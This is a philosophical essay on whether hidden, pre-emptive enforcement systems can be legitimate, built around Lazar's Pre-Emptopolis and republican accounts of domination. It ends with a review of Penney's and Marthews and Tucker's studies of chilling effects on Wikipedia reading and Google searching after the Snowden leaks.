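Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, calls rule of this kind pre-emptive and contrasts it with coercive rule, in which rulers issue directives and penalise people who disobey. His standard example is a virtual world run by Meta. The company gave avatars a boundary that others could not cross, instead of telling users not to grope one another's avatars. Lazar then imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online world where most residents spend most of their time. Any attempt to assault another resident or steal virtual property fails. Software reads residents' communications and blocks any that break the norms its designers have chosen.

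It seems reasonable for a resident of Pre-Emptopolis to ask what gives its designers the right to decide which actions are possible. If authority were only a right to coerce people or to have them obey, nobody could question the designers' authority, because they coerce nobody and a duty to obey presupposes that people could disobey. Lazar therefore thinks that theories of authority should start with the right to govern, meaning the right to settle, implement and enforce a community's norms. The corresponding duty is a duty not to resist or interfere, which people can have even where disobedience is impossible. He thinks the question of authority would remain even if the designers had died and left only their algorithms running.

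Lazar also draws on Pre-Emptopolis to claim that publicity was an "accidental virtue" of law, a moral benefit that arose because law could not work without it. He compares it to insurance. When nobody could predict who would be unlucky, insurance made lucky people subsidise unlucky ones. If genetic sequencing makes prediction possible, insurers can serve only the lucky, and a society that wants to keep the subsidy has to deliberately arrange and pay for it. Rulers who relied on voluntary compliance likewise had to announce their laws, which gave people a chance to criticise them. Pre-emptive rule, Lazar writes, "can be wholly invisible". He thinks coercive rule can be too, once surveillance and penalties are cheap enough to automate.

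This account fits speed limits and wills better than it fits surveillance. Rules about whose letters officials may open have never had to be public to work, because officials apply them. Kings had to publish their criminal laws because subjects could not obey laws they did not know, but this did not force them to publish their lists of informers. Software makes the problem larger, but a separate argument against secret enforcement was needed long before software existed.

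Publicity may still matter even if it is accidental. Fairness between healthy and sick people, for example, still matters after someone invents a genetic test. But where people don't need rules to guide them, the need for guidance can't justify making the rules public, so publicity needs a different justification.

The hardest test for any such argument is a flawless hidden preventer, an imaginary system that makes every attempted mass killing fail and never affects anyone else. A killer's parcel goes missing, or a laboratory machine produces a harmless protein instead of a toxin. No police arrive, nobody is punished, and nobody outside a small office knows that the system exists. Lazar's earlier paper on duties of explanation offers grounds for publicity that do not mention guidance. These can be set out as three arguments and tested against this system.

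### Checking the operators' limits

The argument from accountability runs:

1. Power is legitimate only if its holders keep to limits and other people can hold them to those limits.
2. People can hold someone to a limit only if they can find out whether that person is keeping it.
3. People cannot find this out about the operators of a system that is hidden from them.

So the operators' power is not legitimate.

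The limits in premise (1) apply at different times. Lazar wants restrictions set in advance on what a power may be used for, procedures to follow while using it, and ways to challenge or replace the people in charge afterwards. The last of these most obviously requires publicity.

The flawless preventer never breaches its limits, so people would have nothing to complain about. Lazar could answer that people should be secure against bad decisions as well as free of them. He argues that people who don't know how officials make decisions must assume a substantial chance that officials decide unreliably. But people who have never heard of the preventer assume nothing about it, and their actual risk is zero by stipulation. So publicity would give them no further protection from mistakes in this case.

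That is a smaller loss than it seems, because nobody living under a hidden preventer could know that it was flawless. Suppose that 50 million people each make 200 payments a year, and that the system wrongly blocks one payment in ten million. A thousand lawful payments then fail every year. Each buyer sees a message about a technical fault, puts it down to bad luck, and has no reason to look for the other 999. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, which Lazar discusses, the victims at least had something to take to court, because an automated system had posted thousands of people demands to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged their incomes under a rule it should not have applied.

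A hidden preventer could also change without anyone noticing. People can see a builder moving a wall, but the operators could extend the preventer from preventing massacres to preventing strikes by editing an instruction. Lazar observes that one person can alter how a platform treats billions of users, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he changed Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts. Facebook's users knew that the News Feed existed, but people would not know that a hidden preventer did.

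Premise (1) still has some force in the case of the flawless preventer. Its operators keep to their limits only because they choose to, and nobody else could make them. Whether that is objectionable when they always choose well depends on whether people have a claim to control the operators or only to be treated well.

### Authorising a hidden power

The argument from authorisation does not depend on mistakes at all:

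1. People have the right to govern others only if those others have authorised them to do so.
2. Authorisation works only if the people giving it know what they are authorising and can withdraw it.
3. People can neither understand nor withdraw their authorisation of a system that is hidden from them.

So the operators have no right to govern.

Lazar's comparison between secret authorisation and uninformed consent supports premise (2). People can also withdraw consent, so it must be possible to tell whether it still holds. He adds that if you lend a friend your car while you are abroad, your neighbour has good reason to stop the friend from driving off until the friend produces the keys or some other proof of permission. Neither this point nor the example of the litter constables applies to the preventer, which sends nobody into the street. But authorisation must still be informed and revocable,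 and the preventer fails both requirements.

An opponent can reject premise (1). Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, hold that the right to rule comes from ruling well, and a flawless preventer is about as competent as a ruler could be. Lazar replies that even the subjects of a wise and benign dictator have good reason to overthrow him just because he is a dictator. This reply is persuasive about dictators, who run everything, but less so about an office that only stops massacres. Anyone who would rather live unknowingly under the preventer than accept one preventable massacre per decade has a reason to resist Lazar's reply.

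An opponent could also accept premise (1) and claim that the public authorised the preventer in general terms. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing which instruments the surgeon will use, so perhaps voters who tell a government to keep them safe have authorised whatever methods that takes. But the patient knows there will be an operation. To give similar consent, voters would need at least a public law that allowed hidden prevention of mass killing. They could repeal that law, but because it was public, the system would no longer be hidden in the original sense.

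Courts could insist on this step through a constitutional "clear statement rule" against secret law, which *Secret Law* proposes as a way to force democratic deliberation. Under such a rule, judges refuse to read a drastic power into a statute unless the legislature has plainly granted it. A minister could not then rely on a vague phrase about public safety to authorize the preventer.

Public authorisation can also fail to reach whoever runs the enforcement system. Benjamin calls secrecy "indirect" when it results from inaction, as when a government hires a private company and never extends open-government laws to it. The preventer might be hidden in this way without anyone declaring it secret. Lazar asks for an audit trail that shows who made each decision and traces their authority back to the public. He thinks copyright enforcement already fails this test. Governments leave it to online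 platforms, which remove too much to avoid liability and so rewrite the law without anyone's permission.

### Standing as equals

Lazar's remaining argument is about what kind of relationship hidden rule creates:

1. Power is legitimate only if the people who hold it and the people subject to it can still stand in relations of equality.
2. Social relations consist partly of how the people in them understand them.
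3. So people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals do not have equal relations with them.
4. People living under a hidden system cannot tell this about its operators.

So hidden power is not legitimate.

Premise (2) is plausible. Suppose a husband reads all his wife's messages, never acts on what he reads, and would be horrified to hurt her. She thinks they respect each other's privacy. Even if he is kind to her every day, she is mistaken about what kind of marriage she has.

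Step (3) is harder to accept. A hiring panel that hides applicants' names and marks everyone by the same standard may treat two candidates as equals, even if neither can ever find out. Lazar concedes that equality is partly objective, since mistakenly believing that you are not being treated as an equal cannot by itself make it true. It seems odd, then, that justified uncertainty about whether you are being treated as an equal could mean that you are not.

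The argument works better if it relies on an inequality that exists whether or not anyone notices it. The preventer's operators can examine everyone's affairs and change what everyone is able to do, but nobody else can examine the operators or change what they do. This would be true even if the system were flawless. Publishing the system would not remove the inequality, but it would let other people do something about it.

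In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar says that the demands on a power should vary with the interests at stake, the range of choices it covers and how concentrated it is. The preventer blocks no choice that the gardener would ever make. But it has to examine all of the gardener's messages and purchases to recognise the few choices it exists to stop, and a handful of people control it. Lazar also says that legitimacy comes in degrees. It may be fairest to say that the flawless preventer's hiddenness makes it much less legitimate, but that this leaves open whether saving lives could justify it anyway.

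Lazar's other complaint about pre-emption is that it removes the option of resistance. That loss matters when people can no longer object to the system, for example by arguing that it has started blocking medical research, but not when they can no longer commit a massacre. People can object publicly to a speed limiter on every car even though it stops them speeding, but they can't organise against a payment fault that they think is an accident.

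### Auditors in the public's place

Perhaps a few trusted experts could inspect the preventer while everyone else did not know about it. Lazar accepts a version of this. He agrees that some systems stop working if people know enough to game them, and says officials can explain these to the public's representatives instead. A military that uses AI against an enemy owes the enemy no explanation, but it should explain its decisions in a secure setting to the representatives citizens have entrusted with oversight.

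Auditors of this sort largely answer the argument from accountability, because they could find the thousand blocked payments that the buyers could not. They do not answer the argument from authorisation unless the public knows that the auditors exist and what kind of power they oversee. If the auditors are secret too, people have authorised neither them nor the operators, and nobody would notice if the auditors lost their independence from the operators. Rudesill's proposals for governing secret law take account of this. They would have several bodies within government review secret law and give Congress access to all of it. They would also require public notification whenever the government creates a secret law, set presumptive dates for its expiry and publication, and ban secret criminal law.

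It also matters who appoints the auditors. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, often reaches decisions that Lazar considers reasonable and procedurally impeccable. He still thinks it lacks authority to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally. Abiri similarly argues that procedures borrowed from courts can make content moderation look fair but cannot give the public a reason to accept the company having so much power over public speech.

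The auditors would also need something to check. A common objection to demands for explanation is that patients sensibly prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has randomised trials, well-founded trust in doctors, and doctors whose interests match their patients'. Evidence about a preventer is much harder to get. If, without a preventer, someone would attempt a massacre once every ten years on average, there is about a 61% chance that five years would pass without an attempt, so a useless preventer would probably have a perfect record over that time. The auditors could examine the people it stopped, but they often could not tell whether a person who never received a parcel would have killed anyone. Cryptographic checks could help to prove that the operators ran the software they claimed to run, but not that it stopped the right people.

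### Published rules that nobody can understand

One of King Rex's codes was public but failed because nobody could understand it. A government that released the screening software's code might have the same problem. Publication removes only secrecy, which Lazar distinguishes from complexity, where a system has too many parts for people to understand, and from inscrutability, where a model has learned patterns that even experts cannot follow.

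The government could publish its entire instruction to a language model, "flag signs of a planned mass killing", and every adult could read it without being able to predict which messages the model would flag. Lazar raises this problem about the first "constitution" that Anthropic published for its model Claude. The document listed overlapping principles without ranking them. Readers could see the principles, but the model did most of the interpreting and weighing.

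Lazar asks for explanations of the whole decision system, including the people and procedures around the model, since he does not require citizens to understand every detail. For screening, the government would say what data the developers trained the model on. It would report whether similar people get similar results, which it could test, for instance, by changing a sender's apparent religion and checking whether the same message still produces a match. It would also say how easily small changes in a message alter the result and which officials are responsible for errors.

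Abiri recommends similar substitutes where explaining each decision is impractical: stable published principles, short letters in plain language when a decision has serious consequences, and a reliable way to have someone review the decision. But Abiri values explanations because they help people recognise a power as rightful, and a soothing letter could achieve that without being accurate. Lazar's standard is stricter because it requires a justified understanding. He notes that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt feel that they understand American politics. Of Abiri's substitutes, review is the most useful to a buyer whose payment was wrongly blocked, because it can reverse the decision even if neither the buyer nor the reviewer understands why the model made it. But the buyer can ask for a review only after learning that a system, and not a network fault, stopped the payment.

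## Feeling controlled, being controlled and being dominated

When a hidden system blocks a lawful payment, it controls what the buyer can do, but the buyer feels only annoyed with the bank. A shopper may feel watched all afternoon by a camera that stopped working years ago. Under premise (3), a design succeeds only if it prevents the harm without anyone feeling controlled, which would count against the camera but not the payment system. This strange result comes from treating felt control as the same thing as interference, domination or loss of privacy.

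### Four things that can come apart

People who are snowed in at home feel restricted, but they feel controlled only if they think somebody is keeping them there. Feeling controlled also takes more than a belief. Most people believe that the tax office has a file on them, but on most days they feel nothing as a result.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. On this definition, a minister who falsely denies that the government reads messages interferes with a journalist who relies on the denial when writing to a source. The minister has misled the journalist about whether the message is private, which is interference even if the software blocks nothing.

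Domination doesn't require interference. An employer who could fire staff for their political opinions, but lets them say what they like at election time, still dominates them, because they speak only with the employer's permission. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it extends to people's basic liberties. These are choices that everyone can make at once and that matter for living well in a particular society, such as communicating, moving house or making contracts.

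Philosophers disagree about what privacy is. On one view described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics*, privacy depends on how much access other people have to you. The gardener then loses some privacy when the software reads a message about fertiliser, even if the gardener never finds out. Thomas Scanlon instead holds that people need zones where they can assume nobody is monitoring them, so that they don't have to stay alert. When screening is secret, the gardener stays relaxed but is wrong to assume that nobody is monitoring.

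The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives an example of how someone can feel controlled without being dominated. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. At midnight she pleads for the key and he refuses. She may well feel controlled, but Bob is following her instructions and has to answer to her. The table gives three other cases.

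| Case | Felt control | Interference | Domination | Loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea asks Bob for the key at midnight | Yes | Yes, on her own instructions | No | No |
| An employee has never noticed that the boss could fire them for their opinions | No | No | Yes | No |
| A flatmate glances at an open diary and forgets it | No | No | No | Yes |
| A shopper worries about a broken camera | Yes | No | No | No |

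The last row assumes that the shop does not know the camera is broken. If the shop left the broken camera up as a bluff, it would be misrepresenting the shopper's options, which is interference.

### Why the same rule can feel different

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm described reactance, the urge people tend to have to regain a freedom when they feel that someone is taking it away. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them, when the threat is greater, and when more of their freedoms are threatened. People may do the forbidden thing, do something similar, get angry with whoever forbade it, or simply want it more.

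Brehm and colleagues tested the last of these in *The Attractiveness of an Eliminated Choice Alternative* (1966). Students rated some records and expected to choose one to keep. When they came back, the experimenters told some of them that the record they had ranked third had not arrived in the shipment. These students tended to rate it higher than before, even though they had not particularly wanted it.

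People feel reactance only if they think they had the freedom in the first place. The gardener, who has always assumed that messages are private, may mind a screening act more than someone who grew up with one. A citizen with no interest in toxins might even look some up out of spite. This would harm nobody, but it could cause a false alarm for the analysts.

In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, the same event can put pressure on people in one setting and help them in another. A reward, a deadline or a limit is controlling when people experience it as pressure to behave in a certain way. It is informational when they feel that it tells them something useful and leaves the decision to them. The theory predicts that controlling events weaken intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake.

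In *Setting Limits on Children's Behavior* (1984), Richard Koestner, Ryan and colleagues asked young children to paint and gave two groups of them the same limit, which was to keep the paints tidy. They gave it to one group as an order about what good children should do. They told the other group that slopping paint around can be fun, but that the materials had to stay nice for the other children. Later, when the children could do as they liked, the first group spent less time painting than the second.

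A government could likewise announce a screening act with a warning to potential criminals, or with an explanation of the danger, the limits on the analysts and the way to complain. In *An Ethics for the New (and Old) Surveillance*, the sociologist Gary Marx asks whether a given form of monitoring treats people as citizens due respect or as objects that must serve an organisation. He thinks that applying a sensitive technique to everyone implies that they are guilty until proven otherwise. A kind explanation may soften that message, but a government could also write one for a system with no limits, so we can learn little about the system from the fact that people feel better after reading it.

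Both theories allow for someone who knows about monitoring but does not feel controlled. Reactance requires a threat to a freedom the person cares about, and an event is controlling only if the person experiences it as pressure. Premise (2), that people who know someone is monitoring them feel controlled, is therefore a claim about how people usually react, and only experiments and surveys can test it.

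### The empty watchtower

Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the Panopticon, that worked by making people feel watched. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the cells formed a ring around a central tower. Windows let the supervisor see into every cell, while louvres kept the prisoners from seeing the supervisor. Since the prisoners could never tell when someone was looking, Bentham expected them to behave as if someone always was.

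In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Michel Foucault considered the main point of the panopticon to be that prisoners would behave the same way even when the supervisor was away. A prisoner can always see the tower but can never check whether anyone is in it, so he polices himself. Foucault thought that schools, barracks, hospitals and factories had come to work in much the same way.

A prisoner under an empty watchtower feels watched when he isn't, but the prison still dominates him because he is locked in a cell and the staff will return. People can also feel controlled when they are neither controlled nor dominated. Suppose a dictatorship has built a watchtower above a village. The regime falls and the guards flee, but the villagers don't hear about it for a week. They keep lowering their voices as they pass the tower, and they feel as controlled as they did the week before, although nobody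 is watching them, interfering with them or able to punish them.

A screening system that nobody feels is the reverse of Bentham's prison, because it monitors people constantly without making them feel watched. It also loses the deterrent effect of feeling watched. A prisoner who fears the tower may decide not to attack another prisoner. But nobody decides against a massacre for fear of a system they have never heard of, so the system has to catch every plot.

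### The hidden guardian

Now suppose a guardian watches everyone in secret and would step in only if someone tried to do serious harm. (Tegmark's protector god does this on a larger scale.) The gardener never tries, so the guardian never steps in.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, used a similar figure to argue against the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide and will intervene only if Jones is going to choose something else, which he might predict from a facial twitch that always precedes one of the choices. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants. Jones had no alternative, but "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence".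 Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, and adds that a machine could take Black's place.

By the same reasoning, the gardener deserves full credit for living peacefully. But being responsible for an action is different from being free to do something else. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) imagines a person who finds every door open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will. The doorkeeper has "standby control", since the person gets through only because the doorkeeper allows it.

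The gardener lacks the option of committing a massacre, even though the gardener never wanted it and nobody should have it. Pettit argues, following Isaiah Berlin, that losing an option you don't want still affects your freedom. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. The larger question is whether the guardian could also remove other options.

*Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, by the philosopher Neil Levy, gives a reason to doubt that a guardian who does nothing can be left out of the description. Levy imagines interveners who stand ready to help. Suppose, for instance, that a device would steady a surgeon's hand if it started to shake. The surgeon seems able to operate even on days when the device does nothing. If an idle helper can add to what people are able to do, it is hard to see why an idle blocker can't subtract from it. Levy uses the point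 against Frankfurt's view of responsibility, but it also supports Pettit's view that the doorkeeper matters.

On the standard republican position, as Laborde (2024) puts it in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, feeling unfree is neither necessary nor sufficient for being unfree. A slave who doesn't know he is a slave is still unfree, and a free person doesn't become unfree by wrongly thinking she is a slave.

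Someone who wants to defend the guardian might prefer the philosopher Niko Kolodny's account, on which the basic complaint is about ranking below another person. As Pettit reads Kolodny, subordination exists only if the people involved register it, for instance because the weaker one feels afraid or grateful, so a guardian nobody knows about would not subordinate anyone. Pettit objects that, on this view, a wife whose husband has legal power over her could end her subordination by being defiant, or he could end it by being nice, without any change in the law. This seems a good objection, and it applies to the guardian too. If the gardener found out about the guardian after ten years, the natural complaint would be about those ten years, not just about the moment of finding out.

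### Why a designer should care about the feeling

If the feeling is such a poor guide to the facts, a designer might decide to ignore it. There are three reasons not to.

The simplest objection to feeling controlled is that it is unpleasant. Marx notes that many people feel uncomfortable about airport screens, hidden cameras and drug tests even while they favour security. These attitudes can be consistent, just as someone can dislike the dentist and still go, but a design that gives the same protection with less discomfort is better.

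Felt control also changes what people do. Laborde gives the example of a lodger whose landlord could evict her at any time. She avoids making friends nearby and keeps looking for another home, so the threat affects her life even if the landlord never acts on it. People who think software reads their messages may similarly avoid certain words, and they may get so good at it that the analysts never bother them, but that wouldn't make them freer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a slave who avoids the whip by learning to read his master's moods.

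The remaining reason is that felt control can weaken people's own motives for acting well. Before introducing Black, Frankfurt compares several people who have each decided to do something and are then threatened with something terrible unless they do it. One panics, forgets his decision and acts only out of fear. Another acts on his original reasons, although the threat would have been enough to move him. Self-determination theory suggests that pressure can gradually turn the second kind of person into the first. Black avoids this risk because Jones never learns about him, which is probably the best argument for unfelt enforcement.

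This argument is weaker for mass murder, since the gardener will hardly lose the motive not to kill people. The motives at risk are more ordinary, such as the willingness to sit down with a troubled cousin instead of leaving it to the software. Trust may also suffer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Bentham's prisoners would have had no chance to show they could behave without a guard, and that people who discover someone has been watching them may reasonably ask why they should trust a person who doesn't trust them.

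Feeling unfree is sometimes also evidence of being unfree. Laborde discusses young men from racial minorities who fear the police in countries where the law formally protects them. Whether an officer could get away with attacking them depends on things like whether colleagues would cover it up, which outsiders find hard to measure. Black parents in the United States pass on what they know in "the talk", which teaches their children how to survive meeting a police officer. Laborde argues that in such conditions a warranted feeling of being unfree can be part of what makes someone unfree. The feeling is warranted only if the evidence behind it is not false. If members of a religious minority feel that a screening system is aimed at them, its designers should therefore check the system before rewriting the leaflet that explains it.

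### When nobody contests the power

Republicans, in the philosophical sense of people who think of freedom as the absence of domination, have a serious objection to making enforcement unfelt:

1. Officials dominate citizens unless citizens can control how they use their power.
2. Citizens control officials partly by contesting what they do, in court, in the press and in the street.
3. People contest only power that they notice.

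If officials have unchecked power and stop people from feeling it, they make the domination worse, because they remove one of the few things that might have limited that power.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes Michael Thompson's related worry that domination today works less through threats than through values that lead people to accept it without thinking of objecting. Rousseau recommended something similar for his pupil.

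The third step is true of the public as a whole but not of each person. If parliament has published a screening act and 49 million people forget about it, one campaigner can still take the government to court. The objection is therefore much stronger against undisclosed or denied monitoring, which gives the campaigner no basis for a case, than against monitoring that people merely don't notice.

Sparing people the feeling of being controlled also has some value. Laborde thinks that a slave who knows he is a slave is less free than one who doesn't, because he also has to live with the uncertainty and plan around it. Hiding a power can reduce that part of the burden while increasing another. Similarly, a painkiller helps someone with a broken leg, but it doesn't heal the leg, and without the pain they may go on walking on it.

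### A guardian that can do only one thing

A defender of the guardian could reply that it is good, or that it is narrow. Philosophers have argued about the first reply in the case of superintelligent AI. Morgan Luck says in *Super-AI*, Charles Sturt University's summary of his work, that such an AI need not leave people less free if it is the right kind of agent. It would give them as much freedom as possible while still being able to interfere for the right reasons. Sparrow (2023) had already answered this sort of view in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, writing that "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

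Sparrow has the stronger argument if domination is what matters, because goodness affects how someone will use a power but doesn't reduce the power itself. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the aim is not to improve the master but "to render him less of a master". An awkward consequence is that if merely being able to interfere is enough for domination, a gentle giant dominates everyone on the bus. The usual answer, which the encyclopedia also reports, is that domination depends on what people can do without risking punishment. The giant would go to prison if he hit someone, but the operators of a hidden guardian risk nothing as long as nobody knows where to look.

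The second reply is stronger. Suppose the guardian can do nothing except stop mass killings. Killing people is not a basic liberty, since people cannot all exercise it at once. So on Pettit's own account, this guardian would not threaten anyone's status as a free person.

Pettit's example of life-savers shows how narrow the guardian's powers would have to be. A local council hires life-savers who can only carry out a few ready-made plans, such as what to do when a current pulls a swimmer out to sea, so they have little power over anybody on the beach. If they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the beachgoers. A guardian that interprets messages is uncomfortably close to life-savers with that unlimited power. The instruction to stop mass killings is narrow, but somebody or something has to decide what counts as planning one, and a broad enough interpretation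 could include a strike at a hospital.

The guardian also has to read everyone's messages. If the gardener minds who reads them, writing privately to a friend and writing to a friend while the guardian reads are different options, and the guardian has replaced the first with the second. This extends Pettit's view, which counts an option as replaced when someone attaches a drawback that matters to the person choosing. Liberals who define freedom as the absence of interference might agree for their own reasons. Goldwater argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference, and that some interference is worth accepting because it protects people from more interference. On that approach, reading the messages counts against the guardian even if it never blocks anything, and the lives it saves count in its favour.

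### If nobody can check the binding

So far the story has simply stipulated the guardian's limits. Now suppose the limits are real but nobody outside the guardian's office can verify them.

What keeps the guardian within its limits matters. If the operators have simply promised to stop only massacres, the limits are a kind of self-restraint, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neorepublicans do not accept that self-restraint reduces domination at all. A secret committee that held the operators to their task would itself need watching, as secret auditors would. The guardian would be easiest to defend if it were a machine that physically could not do anything except stop massacres and that nobody could alter.

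Republicans disagree about that machine. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect us just by being there, whether or not we know about them. By analogy, a perfect secret lock would protect the gardener from the operators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Frank Lovett thinks power stops being arbitrary only when effective rules control it reliably and are "common knowledge to all persons or groups concerned", so even a perfect secret lock would leave the operators' power arbitrary.

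The disagreement has little practical importance, because the people under the guardian, like those under the hidden preventer, could not tell whether the lock was real. Pettit says that someone dominates you if they have the power to interfere with you, whereas the possibility that someone will one day gain that power is only a risk. If the lock works, the gardener faces a small risk that somebody will break it. If the lock is just a story the operators tell visitors, the operators already dominate the whole country.

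This also affects people whom the guardian stops by mistake. Pettit thinks that when the state decides against you, you should have good reason to believe it was just tough luck and didn't depend on officials' ill will. A buyer who blames the network for a failed payment believes this, but has no good reason to, and couldn't tell an honest error from a grudge.

A guardian that can act only to prevent one harm therefore might not dominate anyone, but if that limit can't be verified, it can't justify the guardian to the people under it. It is also hard to believe that a real lock would need no maintenance, and anyone who can repair or update it has standby control over everyone the guardian watches.

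### A version of premise (3) worth keeping

In its original wording, premise (3) is too strong. "Anyone" includes the would-be killer, and a design hardly fails if the killer feels watched and gives up. None of the reasons for caring about felt control shows that it has to be zero, either. Discomfort, lost conversations and weakened motives all come in degrees, and people accept some of each in exchange for traffic laws and airport security. A more defensible version is:

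(3a) The design succeeds only if it prevents the harm and doesn't make people who mean no harm feel more controlled than is worth bearing.

Suppose the 50,000 people in the original example feel only slightly watched, and the system stops a massacre every few years. By (3a), the design could easily be a success. If the same 50,000 people stopped seeing their doctors, it might not be a success.

Taken alone, (3a) still favours concealment, since people hardly feel controlled by a secret system. But this doesn't show that the operators have any less power, and it depends on keeping people ignorant of something they might want to contest. Designers can also lower felt control by reading fewer messages, narrowing what analysts may do with them, or proving to outsiders that the limits hold. These measures give people less reason to feel controlled, and they still work once people know about them.

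## Whether knowing about monitoring makes people feel controlled

Premise (2) of the original argument is that people who know someone is monitoring them feel controlled. This isn't true of everyone, since most people rarely think about the tax office's file on them, but it could still be true of many people, or of some kinds of monitoring. A government considering publishing a screening act would want to know how many people would mind and what they would be reacting to.

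"Knowing about monitoring" can cover four different things:

- knowing that it exists, as the gardener does after reading about the screening act in a newspaper;
- being reminded of it, for example by a notice above the box where the gardener types messages;
- thinking its purpose hostile, perhaps because the gardener suspects that the government really wants to find its critics;
- expecting consequences for oneself, such as a police visit after an order of fertiliser.

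Premise (2) mentions only the first. If the other three cause most of the feeling, a government could publish how it enforces its rules without making many people feel controlled.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described mass surveillance of phone records and of data held by large internet companies. The leaks resemble an experiment on the first variable, because the surveillance had been going on for years and the public suddenly learned much more about it.

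In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared Wikipedia reading before and after the June 2013 leaks. He counted views of 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19% (Penney gives 19.5%).

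A simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up any general decline in Wikipedia's traffic. Penney therefore fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after:

*views* = β₀ + β₁ × *month* + β₂ × *after* + β₃ × *months since the leaks*

Here *after* is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, so β₂ measures a sudden change in views and β₃ measures a change in the slope. Penney left out the article on Hamas because its traffic rose sharply during two conflicts in Gaza. The other 47 articles immediately lost 693,617 views, or 24% of their May total. Their views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month. Views across Wikipedia also fell by 15% that June, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that might be a chilling effect.

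Penney also compared the 30 articles that raised the most privacy concerns with articles about security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. Traffic fell by 26% in the first group and 19% in the second, but only the first drop was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show that the two drops differ from each other. Correcting for the similarity between each month's traffic and the last widened the gap, with drops of 25% and 7%. Traffic to articles about infrastructure, such as "Bridge", hardly changed.

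The study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. The US Department of Justice paid a statistician to check the study. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (Salzberg, 2019) reports that 35 of the 48 articles had their highest monthly views before May 2013. This objection is fairly weak on its own, since one news story can make an article's views peak in any month. But Salzberg also pointed out that total views peaked in April and were already falling in May, before the public had heard of Snowden.

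In April 2013, two days after the Boston Marathon bombing, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. Views of the ammonium nitrate article reached 138,363 that month, about three times the average of the months on either side. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, replaced that figure with the average of its neighbours and still found a drop in June. He also argued that the four most privacy-sensitive articles all fitted a chilling effect. But those four are "improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate", so fading interest in the April explosions could have produced much the same pattern.

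Penney's model also makes no adjustment for the season, although a Wikimedia witness testified that English Wikipedia's audience dips in summer, when students are on holiday. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) noted that his data covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) reports that mobile views rose from 12% to 32% of the total during the study. If they rose steadily, the desktop share averaged about 83% before the leaks and 73% after them. That shift alone would have lowered average desktop views by about 12%, more than half of the 19% fall.

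A gradual move to phones cannot explain a sudden drop in a single month, and it should have affected the articles on security and infrastructure too. So the phone problem weakens Penney's evidence for a lasting decline more than his evidence for an immediate one. When Salzberg roughly corrected for phones and added later data, views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level.

The lawsuit did not resolve the dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, the government won in December 2019 because Wikimedia had not produced enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications. Penney's figures support, at most, the conclusion that some readers probably avoided some articles for a while, and nobody can cleanly separate the size of that drop from the effects of the news and the time of year.

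### What people searched for

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures such as how likely it was to cause trouble with the US government or with a friend. Marthews and Tucker then compared searches for sensitive and ordinary terms before and after the Snowden leaks, allowing for differences between terms, countries and weeks.

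Searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user in trouble with the government fell by about 2 points on Google's index, where the average term scored 13. In the United States, they fell by 3.3 points. Marthews and Tucker describe the overall fall as roughly 10%.

They accounted for the time of year better than Penney did. When they ran the same test on 2012, as if the leaks had happened that June, they found no significant change. The fall also appeared in just the five weeks on either side of the leaks, and when they controlled for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA.

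However, some of the "sensitive" terms may have seemed fairly harmless, since the average term scored only 1.55 out of 5 for trouble with the government and a term could be above average with a low score. Google's index also measures each term's share of all searches, not the number of people who searched for it. Outside the United States, people searched less for terms that might cause trouble with a friend, which is an odd response to learning about the NSA unless the news made them more careful online in general. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statisticians' blog StatsChat about an earlier version of the paper, noted a similar fall in other categories of search. Salzberg adds that the effect appeared smaller and was not statistically significant when the 2017 version controlled for more variables.

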